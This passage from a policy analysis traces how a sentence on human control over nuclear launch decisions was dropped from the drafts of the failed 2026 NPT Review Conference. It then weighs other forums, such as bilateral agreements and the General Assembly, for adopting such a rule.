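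The fullest list of supporters is in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. The commentary names the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as endorsing some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

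South Korea, an American ally, is the surprise on this list because it had abstained on Resolution 80/23. Its support suggests that some American allies object more to particular wording, or to the General Assembly's "demand", than to a common rule.

Russia objected and called the reference unnecessary, according to Sethi and Samudra. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also identifies Russia as the opponent and adds in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". Neither account quotes a Russian statement on the paragraph.

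The public debate on Rev.2 did not settle the matter. Delegates began commenting on the draft paragraph by paragraph on 18 May, and the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of that afternoon's session. When they reached operative paragraph 6, Viet said 85 more remained and asked them to stop restating their positions. They ended the day around paragraph 14, and had not yet reached human control, which was in paragraph 59. The plenary meetings were closed by the time Rev.3 appeared, so Russia may have made its decisive objection in private.

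The objection is hard to reconcile with Russia's national report to the same conference, which affirmed "decisive human involvement and judgment" over nuclear weapons. Russia could say that a common sentence was unnecessary because it already did what the sentence required. But Viet's proposed paragraph would have welcomed such statements, including Russia's.

A likely explanation is that Russia accepts the principle but does not want other countries to hold it to a shared version. It can reword a national report whenever it likes, but if it had joined a consensus on human control, every other party could have asked how it was complying. Russia had already told the General Assembly in 2025 that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Its amendments on 18 May fit the same pattern. One would have rewritten a paragraph on transparency so that the principle applied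 equally to all parties and no longer referred specifically to nuclear disarmament.

The words "at all times" could also have been awkward for Russia, because they raise questions about Perimeter, its emergency launch system. No account of the conference mentions this as a reason.

### Whether Russia acted alone

Rauf writes that Russia "alone" opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group. They think these states refused even a softened sentence because they want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations".

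The evidence favours Rauf's account of who objected. Sethi and Samudra name only Russia as an opponent and report no objection from the other four. Those four also had little reason to object, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States had supplied part of the wording, and China had accepted a promise of similar scope in 2024.

The Arms Control Association's weekly reports also suggest this. They record many complaints from the other nuclear-weapon States, but none about human control. France and the United States rejected references to the TPNW, the United States criticised several paragraphs on nuclear testing, and China disliked a call to widen arms control talks to all five.

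There is some evidence for shared responsibility, but it concerns other paragraphs of the draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, but do not list human control among these commitments. Elbahtimy expected Rev.3 to ease the objections of "states reluctant to commit" to limits on military AI, in the plural, but did not name any. Russia is the only government known to have objected, but the last negotiations took place behind closed doors, so another could have supported it without anyone reporting it.

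Sethi and Samudra's criticism is fairer if it means that the other four did little to save the sentence. No published account describes them pressing Viet to keep it, though it was based partly on their own promises. On the last day the American delegate said that the United States had been ready to accept Rev.4, which left out human control. A president looking for text to cut will consider whether anyone would fight to keep a paragraph, as well as who wants it removed.

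### Why there was no agreement

The conference broke down mainly over Iran. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again starting in February 2026. Western governments wanted the outcome document to criticise Iran for failing to cooperate with IAEA inspectors, while Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks, which had hit facilities under IAEA inspection.

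Viet's zero draft expressed concern about Iran's compliance in one paragraph and about the attacks in another. In Rev.1 he removed the specific reference to the attacks, and neither side was satisfied with what was left. On 18 May the United Kingdom asked for a sentence recalling that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Russia replied that only 19 of the board's 35 members had voted for that finding, and that no Review Conference had ever commented on a named country's compliance in this way. Iran asked for both paragraphs on the subject to be deleted. South Africa wanted the passage about the attacks restored. Canada, which would have preferred stronger criticism of Iran, said the text was already near "the floor of what we can accept".

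A single paragraph of the last draft was in square brackets, which usually mark text still in dispute. It ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticising Iran by name and that Iran refused to accept it.

Viet withheld the draft so that neither the United States nor Iran would have to block it in public, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that "no one blocked consensus", because he had seen that there was none to block. The United States blamed Iran anyway, and Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference to distort the facts.

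A compromise on Iran might not have prevented the failure. Viet called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for it but said there were other difficulties. At midnight before the final day, he had dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons, the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries and safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant. NPT News in Review reported that many delegations criticised the result in their closing remarks. Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference to the draft, even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

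### What agreement would have meant for human control

Even if the conference had agreed on a final text, it would not have included Guterres's call, because the sentence on human control had been dropped before the final dispute. Of the two countries with the most nuclear weapons, the United States was ready to join a consensus on the remaining text, and Russia said it deeply regretted that Viet had not put that text to the conference.

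If the parties had adopted Rev.4, Guterres could have claimed a small success. He had asked that their discussions "lay the groundwork" for the treaty to evolve, and talks about the risks and benefits of new technology would have been a start. But the parties would also have approved a document from which they had visibly removed the reference to human control. An opponent could have cited that in 2031 as a sign that they had considered the idea and rejected it, so adopting Rev.4 might have been no better for his call than the collapse was.

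Supporters did lose a useful procedure in the collapse. In Rev.3, Viet proposed that each nuclear-weapon State answer questions about its national report in its own session. The UN would have collected the questions from other parties in advance. A delegation could have asked Russia what makes human judgment "decisive", or asked France and the United Kingdom which actions they consider critical. Viet weakened the plan in the last draft by limiting it to the next review cycle and moving the sessions to a "private plenary". On the final afternoon, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to splitting up the draft, and the proposal failed.

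Guterres said he was disappointed with the outcome, The Express Tribune reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, his disarmament chief, urged governments to take three failures in a row "very seriously". She told the nuclear-weapon States they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their treaty promises while they neglected their own duty to disarm.

In October, Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) said that the conference had "failed to address" the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. That is accurate about the outcome, but delegates discussed the subject for two weeks and nearly agreed on a sentence about it.

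### Whether the NPT is the right place

People who think the treaty is a suitable place for the rule can point out that the sentence appeared in three drafts and had support from the Non-Aligned Movement and an American ally. Russia reportedly objected that the sentence was unnecessary, not that the treaty has nothing to do with launch decisions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could hardly make the second objection either, since in 2022 they had asked a Review Conference to endorse their own pledge. The five nuclear-weapon states also owe the other parties something for giving up nuclear weapons, and they don't have the same obligation in any other forum.

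The case against pursuing the request through the NPT is mostly practical. Under the consensus rule, one government's objection was probably enough to remove a sentence with wide support, and a dispute about Iran would have prevented its adoption anyway. Disputes over Ukraine and the Middle East had blocked consensus at the two previous conferences. Four nuclear-armed states are also outside the treaty.

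The practical objections are strong enough that supporters should not rely on the NPT alone. The alternatives have different weaknesses.

| Route | Nuclear-armed states it could cover | Who could block it | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Review Conference, 2031 | 5 | Any party | A political commitment |
| Amendment of the NPT | 5 | Any of the five, among others | A binding rule for states that ratify it |
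| Statement by the five | 5 | Any of the five | A political commitment |
| Bilateral agreement | 2 at a time | Either side | A political or binding commitment |
| General Assembly resolution | 9 | Nobody, if it has a majority | A recommendation |

### The next review cycle and an amendment

The parties will hold preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before the next Review Conference in New York in 2031. The Netherlands and several other countries proposed skipping one of the meetings and holding the conference in 2030, but the others did not agree.

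Supporters could bring back the sentence from Rev.2, even though it was not adopted. Negotiators prefer wording that an earlier conference adopted, and on 18 May many of them asked to return to the text of 2010. But delegates also go back to unadopted texts, as Germany did when it asked to reuse a phrase from the draft that failed in 2022.

Russia would still have to change its mind, and five years is a long time to wait. The American nuclear command took about 17 months to go from developing AI tools to calling AI "integral" to its mission. By 2031 several countries may have installed systems they would be reluctant to alter.

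An amendment looks even less likely to succeed, because Russia would have to ratify a legally binding version of a commitment it would not accept even as a political promise. Supporters could still force a debate. Under Article VIII, one-third of the parties, or 64 countries, can require a conference to consider an amendment, and 118 countries, almost all of them NPT parties, voted for Resolution 80/23.

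Non-nuclear states used a similar clause in the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests to call a 1991 conference on extending the ban to all tests. The United States and Britain opposed the amendment, either of them could veto it, and the conference ended without adopting it. Governments agreed on a comprehensive ban five years later, but through separate negotiations and after the Cold War had ended. An amendment conference on human control would probably also produce publicity but no rule, and it might harden the opposition of governments that resent the pressure.

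### Agreements among the nuclear powers

The five nuclear-weapon States could issue a joint statement without waiting for anyone else. They did so in January 2022, when they affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Each has since said something about human control, and they could probably agree on a sentence saying that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would be narrow, but it would be the first common text on human control to include Russia.

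Recent relations among the five nuclear-weapon states are discouraging. The Arms Control Association describes their dialogue since 2007 as underperforming. The United States wants new talks among the five on strategic stability, and France and the United Kingdom supported the idea on 21 May. China's disarmament director had already dismissed it as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and Russia has ruled out discussing risk reduction in the group. Agreeing on a single sentence would require much less trust than a round of arms control talks, but such a sentence can guarantee little. The month after the five issued their 2022 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

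Two governments can go into more detail than five, and can trade a limit on software for a limit on something else. China and the United States have already agreed on the principle of human control. The most valuable addition would be an agreement between Russia and the United States, which own about 90% of all nuclear weapons, according to Rauf. The New START treaty, the last binding limit on their long-range arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. If they negotiate a successor, they could include a promise of human control and give each other evidence of how a person approves a launch. Russia's main complaint about the General Assembly, that the wrong states were discussing the subject, would not apply to talks with Washington.

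Leaders can easily leave bilateral promises vague. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May, while the Review Conference was debating Rev.1. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about nuclear disarmament. Asked what Xi had promised, Trump answered, "I don't want to say anybody committed".

India and Pakistan could make their own agreement that people will decide on any nuclear launch. Their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities would be a suitable model. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even in years of serious tension. India has already said that people will decide on any launch of its own weapons, and Pakistan has called for a ban on military AI without meaningful human control.

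### What the General Assembly can still do

The General Assembly is the only one of these forums that can address all nine nuclear-armed states without any of them being able to block it. It has done so once, and six of the nine voted against the resolution. Repeating the demand in stronger words would not change their opposition.

The General Assembly could make more progress on the problem Russia and India raised in 2025, that governments have not agreed on what human control means. It could ask a group of experts from nuclear and non-nuclear states to list the functions in nuclear command that need a person's approval, starting with confirming an attack and ordering a launch. The Assembly has set up such groups before, including one on verifying nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers might refuse to take part, and the list would not be binding.

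A clear list from the Assembly could still be useful at a Review Conference or in a bilateral agreement, because diplomats often borrow wording. The phrase "human control and involvement", for example, passed from the 2022 pledge to the 2024 Blueprint and then to Viet's draft.
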